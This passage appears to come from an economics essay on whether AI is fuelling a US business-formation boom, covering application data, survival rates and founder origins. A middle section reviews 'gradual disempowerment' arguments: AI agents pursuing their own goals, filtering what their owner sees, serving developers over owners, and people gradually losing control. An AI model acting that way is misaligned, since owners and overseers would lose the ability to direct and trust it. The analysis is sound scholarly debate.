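Under the model's assumption that people sort themselves by talent, the best founders have already left their jobs, so a layoff releases only weaker ones. But people may also stay in a job because they dislike risk. In that case, many capable founders are still employees, and losing their jobs leads them to start businesses.

Hacamo and Kleiner (2020), in *Forced Entrepreneurs*, tested this using the careers of about 640,000 skilled American workers. They compared graduates of the same sex, college and major who finished a year apart and so entered different job markets. When state unemployment was ten percentage points higher, the share of graduates who started a business was 2.1 points higher, roughly double the usual 2.2%. In a sample asked to choose between lotteries, founders who had graduated when unemployment was high were more cautious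 than other founders. Their firms did at least as well.

In the published version, Hacamo and Kleiner (2022) instead attribute the good results to high earners, who are hit hardest by bad job markets and start more successful firms. Their sample leans towards graduates of selective universities, so we can't infer much from either explanation about a laid-off call-centre worker. Recessions also end and leave graduates' skills intact, which may not be true of displacement by AI.

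Founders who leave failing companies also seem capable. According to *Destructive Creation at Work*, a US Census Bureau working paper, they earned more than other founders before and after leaving, and their start-ups grew faster on average. But many of them may have quit before they could lose their jobs. In the Canadian study, by contrast, the laid-off founders were all people whose employers had officially recorded a layoff. They did better than comparable voluntary founders in simple unincorporated businesses, perhaps because they needed the income more, but they did worse in corporations.

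So it is a mistake to assume that displaced workers make bad founders, but the wider argument doesn't depend on that assumption. The newcomers in the example have the same ability whether entry gets cheaper or wages fall, yet they are better off than before only when entry gets cheaper.

### How to tell the two cases apart

The most useful comparison is between founders' current earnings, including the value of any benefits, and their pay in their old jobs. Comparing their earnings with pay in the jobs now available doesn't help, because founders should earn more than those jobs pay even if their job prospects have collapsed. The comparison with old pay also needs to include people whose businesses have already closed, or it will overstate how well founders do.

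Evidence about people who did not start a business can also help show whether founders were drawn into business or pushed into it. If cheaper entry is drawing workers away, pay and hiring in the occupations they leave should hold up, and might improve as employers compete for those who remain. If poor job prospects are driving the boom, hiring should weaken before the new businesses appear. Established owners' costs should also fall if AI makes running a business cheaper, although new competitors may take away some of the gain.

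It would help to know how each founder's last job ended. Canadian employers must report whether a worker quit or was laid off, which let d'Astous and colleagues identify displaced workers precisely. Palagashvili told the Senate subcommittee that American household surveys can't show whether a move into self-employment reflects a new opportunity, reduced hiring or both. A fall in the share of founders who plan to hire can't show this either, because AI also lets enthusiastic founders manage without staff.

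A recovery in hiring would also help show whether poor job prospects or cheap entry caused the boom. If poor job prospects caused it, and the wage in the example returned to 60 while entry still cost 20, only 20 of the next 100 people would start businesses. If cheap entry caused it, 40 still would. Existing founders might respond more slowly because they have already paid to enter. Still, in a model of long-run growth by the economist Poschke, rising wages lead the owners of marginal firms to close them and take jobs. This test requires job prospects to recover, which they may not do if AI has worsened them permanently.

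## The case that owners lose influence even when their businesses succeed

A founder can earn a good living from a business and still have little say in it if AI agents choose its products and prices. If millions of owners end up like this, people as a group could collect most of the economy's income but have little effect on what the economy does.

The best-known statement of this worry is *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could erode people's influence until they can't get it back, whereas earlier writing on AI risk mostly described AI systems that suddenly seize power. The economic part of the argument bears most directly on business owners.

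### Why economies have served people

Economies have served people partly because they have needed people as workers and customers. A bakery that wants to keep its baker has to pay a decent wage, and the baker spends that wage in shops, which stock what their customers want. Workers and customers therefore influence the economy without anyone having to plan it.

AI that can do the baker's job removes part of that need. The bakery stops paying the wage, and the shops lose a reason to stock what the baker wants. Competition then spreads the change. Firms that hand tasks to AI have lower costs, and those that also hand over decisions can act faster, so both take business from firms that do neither. Over time, AI systems choose more of what firms buy and build, and more spending goes to things that keep those systems running, such as computing power and electricity. Drago and Laine similarly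 expect governments and employers to invest less in people they no longer need.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how far being needed protects people. People and AI split a fixed stock of resources, and human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is people's share and s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything (x = 1) and s is 1. If AI raises s to 5, people are as well off as before with only a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 1/5 = 1.

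Suppose AI systems pursue their own goals and have no concern for people. If people receive a fifth of output, 80% is left for those goals, so the AI systems benefit from the arrangement only if they would achieve less than 80% as much without human help. If they can achieve at least 80% as much alone, no exchange leaves both sides better off, even though AI has produced plenty for everyone.

The model assumes that AI has its own goals, which many optimists would reject. But Mohseni points out that if AI is only a tool, the bargain is with whoever controls it. A small owner would then be bargaining with a few very large owners, and could be just as dispensable to them.

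### Growing richer with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basics such as land and food because AI-run firms outbid them. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while their share of economic power shrinks.

Suppose people's spending doubles from 100 to 200 while total spending grows from 100 to 2,000. People can buy twice as much, but they now account for only a tenth of firms' sales, so firms have less reason to cater to them. Similarly, people in Mohseni's model are better off with 30% of the resources after AI than they were with all of them before it.

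Relative disempowerment would be hard for an owner to notice. A company with growing profits passes the livelihood test even if its customers are increasingly other companies' purchasing agents and its owner's share of the economy is shrinking.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that this stage might last a long time and feel good. Services would be cheap, and people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. Duvenaud expects this relative disempowerment to become absolute when some basic resource, such as land or power, becomes scarce again. A family's acre of land could then support a huge number of AI systems, and the government might come to see the family's use of it as selfish.

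This last step is the most speculative because it requires the machine economy to grow until it reaches physical limits and the family's property rights to fail at that point. The relative version requires neither and is the one that matters for owners in the near future.

### Why an owner who decides personally may lose

Competition makes it expensive for a business owner to refuse to delegate. In the earlier example, someone who sells booking software to music teachers for $50 a year needs 2,500 customers to take home $60,000. Suppose each customer requires four decisions a year, such as whether to give a refund or a discount. If the owner spends six minutes on each, that takes 1,000 hours a year. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, making these decisions personally costs $30,000 a year, or $12 per customer.

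A rival who leaves these decisions to an AI agent saves that time. If we ignore the agent's cost, the rival can charge $38 instead of $50 and be equally well off. If the first owner matches the price, their income falls to $30,000, and they still work 1,000 hours more than the rival. Delegating therefore pays as long as the agent's mistakes cost less than $12 per customer.

The owner could spend less by reviewing only the 5% of decisions that matter most. This takes 50 hours a year and costs 60 cents per customer, which better judgement could easily earn back. So competition pushes owners to give up routine decisions long before important ones. It would push them to give up important decisions only if agents became so good that the owner's review no longer caught many mistakes, or if business moved too fast for any review.

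Some customers may also pay more to deal with a person. Mohseni cites Altman's view that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. If enough music teachers would pay an extra $12 a year for an owner who answers personally, that owner can stay in business. Customers seem more likely to pay extra for a human barber or therapist than for booking software with a human owner.

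Owners also have their own reasons to be careful about delegating. Gallagher had to honour the prices that Medvi's chatbot invented. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) argues that firms and consumers will give agents meaningful authority only if the agents serve their interests well and somebody enforces clear limits on what the agents may do. Such caution would slow delegation but not reverse it, because owners would become more willing to delegate as agents improved and limits became clearer.

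An owner can also lose influence without formally giving up control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent agents. If the humans in those teams mostly defer to their assistants, and the teams still outcompete others because they are more efficient, important work will reflect human values less. An owner who approves every suggestion within seconds fits this description, even though they officially make every decision.

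### How dependence on AI reinforces itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds that reliance on AI reinforces itself. AI systems begin with emails and administrative work. As they take over more operations, business speeds up, and firms need more AI to keep pace. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again, so switching the systems off becomes harder. Each step seems sensible to the people taking it because it saves time or money.

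The paper doesn't measure how fast this happens, but a small online shop can illustrate the mechanism. If an agent has negotiated with the shop's suppliers for two years, the owner may no longer know which suppliers are reliable or what a fair price is. The owner can switch the agent off at any time, but would then probably run the shop worse than before using it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations that keep the legal authority to stop an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. Its remedies are independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. A large company can keep a few experienced buyers on staff for this purpose, but a solo founder has nobody else to remember how the work is done.

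But founders can hire outside help, which makes dependence on AI easier to reverse than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies. As Medvi grew, Gallagher replaced its AI accounting tools with an accounting firm. Whether a founder can do this depends partly on what other owners do. If most companies stop using accountants, few people will train as accountants, and a founder who wants to give up AI tools will struggle to find one.

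The risk of breakdowns may also keep people from depending on AI completely. In the formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), total dependence is not the best strategy for growth as long as AI can fail. But the independence people keep as insurance may be too small to let them control AI. In the model's example, AI systems that comply with people spread faster than self-directed ones only if people's independence stays above 40%. Similarly, an owner might know enough to keep the shop open during a day's outage, but not enough to judge the AI agent's decisions.

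### Who earns the income and who directs it

The optimists' best reply is that people own the AI. To see why this doesn't end the argument, it helps to look at an attempt to measure the loss of power. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, considers AI that can replace people in both mental and physical work, and proposes this formula:

human economic power = human labour income ÷ (human labour income + AI labour income)

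If people earn 100 in wages and AI's work earns 300, human economic power is 100 ÷ 400 = 25%.

The formula leaves out profit. Software has no bank account, so somebody else receives the 300, and at least part of it normally goes to the owner of the business. Claire Vo pays no salaries to the nine agents at ChatPRD, and whatever this saves can become profit for Vo. Yet the formula gives a lower value for human power when Vo's agents do more work. Stiefenhofer says that economic power shifts to the owners of AI, and those owners are people. The formula therefore gives some information about the position of workers, but very little about people in general.

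The formula's measure of human power also depends on the price of AI's work. Stiefenhofer expects AI to work at almost no cost. If the same work earned 3 instead of 300, measured human power would be 100 ÷ 103, or 97%, although AI would be doing as much as before.

A better measure would separate the income people can claim from the income they decide how to use. The table uses an assumed total income of 400, of which 300 comes from AI's work.

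| What happens to the 300 | Stiefenhofer's formula | Income people can claim | Income people direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own the AI and decide how to use the money | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| People own the AI, but agents reinvest 240 without asking them | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| AI systems keep the money | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The optimists and Kulveit's group disagree most about the middle row. The optimists see owners with a complete claim on income, while Kulveit's group sees owners who have already lost influence over most of the economy, because they direct only their wages of 100 and the remaining 60.

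*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, makes the optimists' case. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income will then go to the owners of capital, who are human, so the human share of income stays the same. It also argues that competition may force owners to let AI run a business without oversight, but gives them no reason to let the AI keep the money. Even if AI systems did earn wages, it adds, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

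This is a strong objection to the bottom row, where AI systems keep the income. It is weaker against the middle row, because an owner who exercises no oversight has also stopped directing the business. The critique also accepts that only a small fraction of people may own much capital. Wide ownership of small businesses could reduce that concentration, but only if those businesses held a substantial share of the economy's wealth.

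When Wiblin raised the ownership objection, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Duvenaud fears that people could likewise become the nominal owners of a vast machine economy that they neither run nor understand, and that others might eventually stop respecting their property rights. But he admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from that economy.

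Neither comparison fits perfectly. The aristocrats lost influence because they didn't own the new factories, whereas founders in the middle row do own the businesses that AI runs. The aristocrats' decline is a better warning for founders whose companies stay small while AI developers capture most of the growth. The kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

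### Whether AI would act for its owner

The middle row of the table may not be a problem if the AI agent is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its owner would want. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could give people more effective control, because the AI would be more competent than they are. Many investors already let a fund manager handle their savings and don't feel powerless.

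For this to work, the owner needs a final say over what the profits are for, which is much cheaper than approving each decision. The owner of the booking software might spend one eight-hour day a year setting the agent's aims and deciding how much money to take out, which would cost about 10 cents per customer. If that is enough to keep control, competition gives owners little reason to give it up. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument mostly think it is enough, at least for aligned AI.

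Other writers doubt that a final say gives an owner much influence if the owner's information comes from the agent. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that an AI system that chooses on someone's behalf is more than a tool, because it can affect how people form their preferences. Suppose an agent runs a shop and writes the only reports the owner sees. When the owner decides each year whether to expand, the agent has already chosen which options and figures to include. The owner might decide differently after a week of talking to customers.

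Owners also can't check everything that capable agents do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will set firms' aims, machines will do the work, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people will take responsibility for the results. It warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity is enormous but people have little control. This could happen even if most agents were well aligned, because owners would have no good way to tell which ones were.

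Small businesses may be safer than large ones in one respect. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* argue that a large institution's AI systems will serve its interests, such as growth, rather than those of the people nominally in charge. A solo founder has no board, departments or other shareholders with competing aims, so if the founder wants to work less and earn less, an AI agent has no institutional reason to resist. But the agent might still serve its developer's interests, and a founder who is losing customers to faster-growing rivals may not feel free to slow down.

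### Whether institutions would push back

The argument also assumes that governments and the public won't stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In these scenarios, society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. People's beliefs about AI could also affect the outcome, just as customers who believe a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A widespread belief that AI was taking control could produce strikes, new laws or political conflict well before AI took control.

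Critics also think a slow process leaves time to respond. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have a strong incentive to fix it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AI agents and owned by people, adds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Human owners also have little reason to let an agent spend company money on its own aims, though this helps only if they notice the spending.

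Politicians may promise to keep people in charge, but Duvenaud expects those promises to have little effect, because a country that slows its own AI risks falling behind others. Mohseni's model gives a rough idea of how much pressure people would need. In the example, a fifth of the resources keeps people as well off as before, and AI no longer needs people at all. People must then be able to impose a cost greater than a fifth of what AI could produce. A fixed cost, such as that of a strike that shuts a certain number of data centres, becomes a smaller share of AI's output as that output grows. This favours acting early, while people still do much of the work.

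Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that people will lose power without a fight. But conflict over AI could also end badly for small owners, and the critique doesn't show that institutions would protect their influence in particular.

In the booking-software example, a rule requiring every seller to review customer decisions personally would remove the careful owner's disadvantage. The rival would also have to spend $12 of time per customer and could no longer profitably undercut the owner at $38. Music teachers would pay about $12 more a year, and a seller in a country without the rule could still offer the lower price.

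## Whether AI has led more people to start businesses, and who they are

All three views start from the idea that AI is turning more people into owners. Americans are certainly applying for more tax numbers. At the current pace, they will file more than six million business applications in 2026, up from 5.6 million in 2025. The Census Bureau (2026) reported 578,926 applications for July, and Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, counted seven months in a row above half a million. Nordqvist (2026), in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, reported 501,609 for October, 6% fewer than in September after seasonal adjustment.

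### More applications, fewer plans to hire

The application form asks when the business will first pay wages, and applicants who give a date are much more likely to become employers. The table compares the Census Bureau's (2025) figures for August 2025 with those in its *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026).

| Applications in the month | August 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
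| With a date for first wages | 40,386 | 35,695 | −4,691 |
| Without one | 433,293 | 495,728 | +62,435 |
| All | 473,679 | 531,423 | +57,744 |

Applications with a wage date fell by 12% while the rest rose by 14%, so the whole increase came from people who gave no date for paying wages. August 2025 was not an unusually good month for hiring plans, since applications with a wage date had just dropped by 8% from July. In FRED's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*, a monthly series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the number stays between 36,600 and 39,100 from November 2025 to March 2026.

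Another Census Bureau series also fell, partly because the Bureau changed its definition. The series counts "high-propensity" applications, which have features that often lead to a payroll, and it fell from 169,871 in August 2025 to 149,714 in June 2026. Between those months, the Bureau stopped counting applications associated with internet sales as high-propensity.

The U.S. Census Bureau expects only about one in 18 of October's applicants, or 27,867, to be paying employees within a year. The expected share in its September release was almost the same, at 29,022 of 534,947 applicants. Applicants who don't become employers include owners who run a business without staff and people who give up.

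The one-in-18 figure is itself a forecast. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), the Bureau had actual counts of applicants who became employers within a year only for those who applied by December 2022, one month after ChatGPT's release. For later applicants, it uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that an application leads to a payroll. If AI now lets the same sort of applicant manage without staff, a model fitted to earlier applicants will predict too many employers, so the fall in planned wages may understate the change.

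The monthly totals also swing for reasons that have little to do with people deciding to open a business. In February 2026, retail applications fell by 30% from the month before, from about 109,000 to 76,926. The national total fell by less, because applications in the other sectors rose slightly overall. People planning to open shops rarely change their minds that fast. The end of a burst of filings by online sellers could explain the drop, but whatever the cause, a single month's record or slump is weak evidence about AI.

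### Whether the growth is where AI is most useful

If AI caused the increase, business applications should have grown most in industries whose work AI can do. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) tests this by comparing applications in 19 sectors in October 2022, just before ChatGPT, and in March 2026. Its index of AI exposure runs from −2.0 for agriculture to 2.0 for finance. For each extra point on the index, applications grew by about 15 percentage points more.

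Business applications in professional services, which include law, accounting and software consulting, rose from 52,600 a month to 76,700. That rise was about two-fifths of the net increase across all 19 sectors. Finance is even more exposed to AI, but its applications grew by only 7%, the same as in construction. With so few sectors, one or two can determine whether exposure and growth appear related.

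Gallacher then split the sectors into 83 narrower industries. When all industries count equally, each extra point of exposure is associated with only 4 more points of growth, which could easily be chance. Weighting industries by their number of applications brings the figure back to 11 points. Weighting makes sense when asking where most new applicants are, but professional services are still a single industry, so the weighted result still depends heavily on them.

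The same method gives a much worse result for businesses that plan to hire. Gallacher's fitted line puts the change in applications with planned wages at −28% in a sector with zero exposure, and each point of exposure adds 11 percentage points. For finance, which has the highest exposure, that gives −28 + 11 × 2.04, or a fall of about 6%. The line therefore predicts smaller declines in more exposed sectors, but no growth in any sector.

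Three other research teams used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each industry's exposure to AI using records of which work tasks appeared in conversations with Anthropic's Claude in December 2024, averaged over the industry's occupations. Software publishing ranks highest and coal mining lowest. They compared industries in the top half of this ranking with those in the bottom half, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. Usage data from Microsoft's Copilot gave similar results.

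*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers only the kind of startup that might attract venture capital, and compares 8,665 markets, each a single industry in one state. In the study of Chinese neighbourhoods described earlier, Cai and colleagues compared places with more and less AI know-how.

| Study | What it counted | Increase linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | Business applications in about 20 US sectors, to April 2025 | 3.8% |
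| Bena and colleagues | New firms in 286 US industries, to 2024 | over 20% |
| Gupta and colleagues | New startups in US markets, to February 2025 | 6% |
| Cai and colleagues | New firms in China | 6% of all new firms, with the whole increase among small ones |

The 20% figure, which has attracted the most attention, deserves the least weight. It comes from Data Axle, a commercial directory of American businesses. The study's summary statistics show about 18,000 new firms a year in this sample, whereas the Census Bureau expects almost 30,000 new employers from a single month's applicants. New firms also take time to appear in directories, so if AI-exposed firms are now listed sooner, the method would count the earlier listings as extra firms.

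Small industries also strongly affect this estimate. The typical industry had seven new firms a year, and growth from seven to nine counts as much as growth from 700 to 900. Bena and colleagues found an increase of 3.8% in Census applications, which cover far more businesses.

The American studies measure only the gap between exposed and unexposed industries, so these percentages don't show how much of the boom AI caused. Suppose 1,000 people a month start businesses in software and 1,000 in catering. If AI persuades 40 would-be caterers to go into software instead, software will have about 8% more new firms than catering (1,040 against 960), but the total will still be 2,000. The Chinese estimate has a similar weakness, since founders may have registered in a neighbourhood with more AI expertise instead of a nearby one with less.

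The national total rose, so switching can't explain everything. AI probably raised business entry in exposed industries by around 4% to 6% up to early 2025, and I don't think these numbers support a much stronger claim. The effect may well be larger now. Gallacher found a small gap between exposed and other sectors in early 2023, which faded for about a year, came back in spring 2024 and kept growing until March 2026. The average over the whole period is too uncertain to tell apart from zero because it mixes the weak early months with the strong later ones.

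### How AI brings people in

Part of the increase comes from people selling AI itself. Bena and colleagues had AI models search startups' websites and other public sources to find out what each company sold. Among startups from 2023 or later with enough evidence to judge, 43% sold a product or service that depends on AI. AI drew in some of these founders, because their companies could not have existed without it. But selling AI products takes skills that a laid-off office worker may not have.

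For that worker, AI matters more as a way to run an ordinary business cheaply. This use is harder to observe, because a bakery that uses a chatbot for its accounts has no reason to announce it. Bena and colleagues found proof of internal AI use for only 13% of the startups they researched in depth, and the true share is probably much higher.

AI also makes it cheaper to find out whether an idea works. Bena and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marchesi and Tang that found patterns of business entry consistent with cheaper experiments. Suppose an idea has a one in 20 chance of earning $100,000, making it worth $5,000 on average. If testing it costs $10,000, it isn't worth trying. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, it is, although 19 out of 20 people who try will still fail. If this explanation is right, many new business applications are inexpensive tests, and a rise in applications is weak evidence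 of how many businesses will last.

Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms that had mostly invested in AI-exposed markets cut their first investment in each startup by about 12% and made 7% to 8% more investments. Their total spending didn't change significantly, so some of the extra startups exist because investors spread the same money over more founders.

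New firms are also appearing in new places, which supports the optimistic view. In the Data Axle figures, the growth in exposed industries came from outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. Counties that already specialised in an industry saw a relative decline in new firms. Bena and colleagues conclude that AI partly replaces the investors and specialist workers that founders used to need nearby. The weaknesses of the Data Axle directory apply here too, but Cai and colleagues' finding of more first-time founders in China points to the same conclusion.

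### Other explanations for the boom

The pandemic helps explain why American business applications, which surged after it began, were already high when ChatGPT arrived, but it is a poor explanation for a gap between sectors that started growing in 2024. Exposed industries might have been recovering from the pandemic, but Bena and colleagues found that their estimates got larger when they left out 2020, and did not change when they allowed for how many firms in each industry had closed during the pandemic.

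Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because largely the same jobs suit both AI and working from home. Gallacher added the share of jobs that people can do remotely to the comparison of narrow industries. Before that, each extra point of AI exposure was associated with 16 more points of growth in applications. After the addition, the link with AI disappeared and turned slightly negative, while the link with remote work stayed strong. Remote work alone also explained more of the differences between industries than AI exposure alone.

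Gallacher replies that an industry suits remote work because its tasks are done on a computer, which is also why AI can do them. Controlling for remote work would then remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. This is reasonable, but if the two can't be separated, the data also can't show that AI, rather than remote work, caused the increase in new businesses. The data on narrower industries are some cause for concern, since applications in those exposed to AI had already risen during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The timing is better evidence for AI. Working from home was already common in 2022, and it is hard to see why it would have started to produce a growing surge of new businesses in spring 2024.

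Interest rates could also create a misleading correlation between AI exposure and business formation. Higher borrowing costs after 2022 probably held back founders who need vehicles, premises or stock more than founders who need only a laptop. Transport, wholesale and construction firms borrow more and are less exposed to AI, so they would fall behind even without AI. Gallacher's comparison does not account for this. Rates had stopped rising by the time the gap began to widen in 2024, so they are unlikely to have caused the widening, though high rates may still have kept the gap open.

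Fraud would be harder to detect. A tax number helps its holder open a business bank account, which is useful to fraudsters as well as founders. Since 2019, the US tax authority has required each application to include the personal tax number of the individual responsible for it. This stops a company from using its existing business numbers to get more, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using a stolen identity. The Census count also can't distinguish a shell company from an honest solo founder, because neither plans to pay wages. Cheaper AI tools may have increased both. Fraudulent filings can't account for additional jobs, so employment data offer a partial check.

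### Smaller firms and the total number of jobs

Bena and colleagues also examined 42,537 young companies listed in Crunchbase, a database of innovative startups, whose staff they could identify on LinkedIn. The average company had 4.6 employees at the end of its first year. After 2022, startups in exposed fields had about 25% fewer employees than if they had followed the trend in other fields, or about 21% fewer after adjusting for the type of business. One-person companies became noticeably more common in exposed fields but not elsewhere.

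The study nevertheless reports that employment in new firms rose by 7% in exposed industries, and that the increase in the number of firms more than made up for their smaller size. But by its own figures, with 20% more firms and 25% fewer employees in each, employment would fall by 10% (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90).

The 7% figure comes from a separate source, government employment records for firms up to a year old. These records cover ordinary employers as well as the innovative startups in Crunchbase, so the figure is the better guide to total jobs. But it is imprecise, with a statistical margin that runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 16%. It is therefore weak evidence that new firms are creating jobs, and weaker evidence against fraud than it first appears.

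Gupta and colleagues also studied existing companies, following 94,789 American startups that opened between 2018 and 2021 and comparing those whose staff did more AI-exposed work with the rest. After ChatGPT's release, a typical startup cut its staff by about 3%. The estimate for a fully exposed startup is about 8%, but hardly any are fully exposed. The cuts began within two quarters and fell mainly on junior employees. They came mostly from more people leaving, rather than from slower hiring.

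Startups whose founders were best able to use AI cut the most jobs. At fully exposed startups, employment fell by about 19% if the founder had a computer science degree, compared with 3% to 5% if the founder had no technical background. If this pattern holds as AI tools get easier to use, other startups may cut more jobs later.

Across whole markets, the new startups roughly replaced the jobs that older ones had shed. Total startup employment in exposed markets was 0.5% lower, which is indistinguishable from no change. This gives some support, at least among startups, to Flight's argument that having more firms can make up for firms being smaller. But the mix of jobs changed. The share of managers and senior staff rose by half a percentage point, and in Bena and colleagues' data software developers went from 6.6% of startup employees to 11.3%. New programming jobs do little for a junior marketing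 assistant who has lost a job at another startup.

### Whether founders were pulled or pushed

Cheaper entry and worse job prospects both raise these counts, so Bena and colleagues looked at where founders came from by tracing the careers of those with LinkedIn profiles. They found such founders for about a third of the startups in their Crunchbase sample.

These founders had worked for 15 years on average. About 70% had been managers or held higher positions, and 78% were men. After 2022, those in exposed fields were somewhat less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education. They increasingly came from occupations where people use AI a lot, such as programming, and the number who described themselves as having AI skills roughly doubled. The gender balance didn't change.

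Bena and colleagues give reason to think that opportunity drew these people in. The share of founders in exposed fields who came from the fastest-growing tenth of employers rose by 4 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The share from the fastest-shrinking tenth did not rise significantly.

That comparison is not conclusive. The estimate for shrinking employers is also positive, at 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with no increase or with one of nearly 7 points, so they don't establish that the rise was larger at growing employers. A growing company can also lay people off. If a software firm hires salespeople while AI replaces its testers, a tester who leaves to start a business was pushed out even though the firm was growing.

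The second reason is pay. Bena and colleagues found that founders in AI-exposed fields were no more likely than other founders to take a pay cut when they started their company. But pay cuts became more common in both groups after 2022, with the share of founders who took one rising by about 13 percentage points in exposed fields and about 15 in less exposed fields. The evidence shows that AI-exposed founders did no worse than the rest, but it doesn't show that they avoided losing income.

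The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied them, predicts what people earn from their job title, location and profile. A founder who calls themselves a chief executive gets a predicted salary whether or not the company has any customers. The architect from Chengdu, who had two products and no income after half a year, could easily appear in such data as well paid. These estimates give some indication of the status of a founder's new job, but almost no evidence of whether it passes the livelihood test.

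Gupta and colleagues followed people who left startups exposed to AI. They were more likely to be out of work for six months or longer, and more of them moved to lower-paid jobs, according to Revelio's estimates. Gupta and colleagues infer that most had not left by choice. If displacement pushed people to start businesses, more of these workers should have become founders, but the number who did so did not rise significantly.

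This is the most direct test of the second view, and the result goes against it. It covers former startup employees, who worked closely with founders and might be expected to start companies more readily than a laid-off insurance clerk. Job losses also fell mainly on junior staff, while the founders Bena and colleagues studied had long careers behind them, and their years of experience did not drop after 2022. In the part of the economy that Crunchbase covers, the people losing jobs and the people starting companies seem to be mostly different.

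Researchers disagree even about the technology sector. Bena and colleagues describe a 2025 study of the sector by Bao, Lou and Sun as one in which AI may have pushed displaced workers into starting businesses. Both accounts could be right if experienced engineers leave good jobs to build AI products while other people start businesses after a layoff. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that occupations such as programming offer founders the most opportunities and have also seen some of the deepest job cuts. A founder's occupation therefore can't show whether that person left a good job or was laid off.

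People with little choice are the least likely to appear in any of these sources. A translator who loses a job and starts invoicing clients under their own name has no reason to create a Crunchbase profile. They may also be missing from the Census count, because people who work for themselves without a company don't always need a tax number, though they often apply for one. If they keep their old job title on LinkedIn, even Gupta and colleagues' method would miss the new business. Yet this is the simple, unincorporated self-employment that Fossen and Sorgner linked to automation risk.

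The case that people are starting businesses because they see an opportunity is strongest for founders of innovative companies, who make up a small part of the boom. Bena and colleagues' career data cover about 15,000 founders over five years. Monthly applications without planned wages rose by more than 62,000 between August 2025 and June 2026, and nobody has yet traced what those additional applicants were doing or earning before they applied.

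## How long businesses last, and what founding out of necessity changes

A founder can replace a lost salary only if the business lasts and pays. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports that, on average for 1994 to 2022, 67.7% of new American businesses with employees were still open after two years, 49.2% after five and 33.9% after ten. These averages imply that about 18% of the remaining businesses close each year during the first two years, but only about 7% a year between the fifth year and the tenth.

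### The latest rates

The newest figures are close to those averages. All are based on data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, though other outlets calculated some of them. The one-year rate below comes from Founder Reports' *Business Failure Statistics*, the five-year rate from Rim (2025), *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, which uses an analysis by the news site Axios, and the ten-year rate from the Bureau itself.

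| Time since opening | Share still open | Group of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77.9% | Opened in the year to March 2024 |
| 5 years | 51.6% | Opened in the year to March 2019 |
| 10 years | 34.7% | Opened in the year to March 2013 |

Founder Reports also gives rates by industry, but they can't be right. In its table, every industry except mining loses a smaller share of its businesses in the first year than the average for all industries.

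The one-year survival rate was 79.6% for businesses that opened in 2015. It has slipped a little since, and each of the last four groups has fallen below that figure. AI can't be the only reason, because some of those businesses opened before ChatGPT existed. The state of the economy matters too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) shows the lowest rates for businesses that opened in 2001 and 2008, both recession years. Nobody will know the five-year rate for businesses started with the help of ChatGPT until 2028 at the earliest.

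### What the official rates leave out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the rates in *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) from the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance, so the rates leave out self-employed people and businesses without employees. A business enters the count when it first reports an employee and leaves when it stops reporting any.

This rule will distort survival rates more as AI takes over employees' work. If the owner of a small design firm replaces its only employee with AI agents, the firm counts as closed unless the owner is also on the payroll, even if its profits have doubled. Survival rates for employers could therefore fall while the owners do better than before.

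The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts places of business rather than companies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a chain's new branch counts as a new opening. The published rates therefore mix first-time founders' businesses with new branches of existing chains, and don't show how the founders' businesses do on their own.

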